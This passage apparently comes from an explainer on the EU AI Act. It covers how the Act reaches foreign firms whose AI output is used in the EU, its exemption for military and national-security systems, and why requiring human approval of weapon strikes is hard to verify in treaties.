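The EU AI Act partly addresses this by covering foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. A lender in New York that uses AI to judge applicants in Paris therefore has to follow the same rules as a French bank. But a foreign manufacturer can use unreviewed AI to run its own factory and still export the goods to Europe.

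The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where the pressure from rivals is strongest. If a country required a person to approve every strike, its enemy's weapons could react faster. It might still keep the rule, because faster weapons can also hit the wrong target sooner. An agreement with its rivals to do the same would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but software that waits for a person's approval may look almost identical to software that doesn't.
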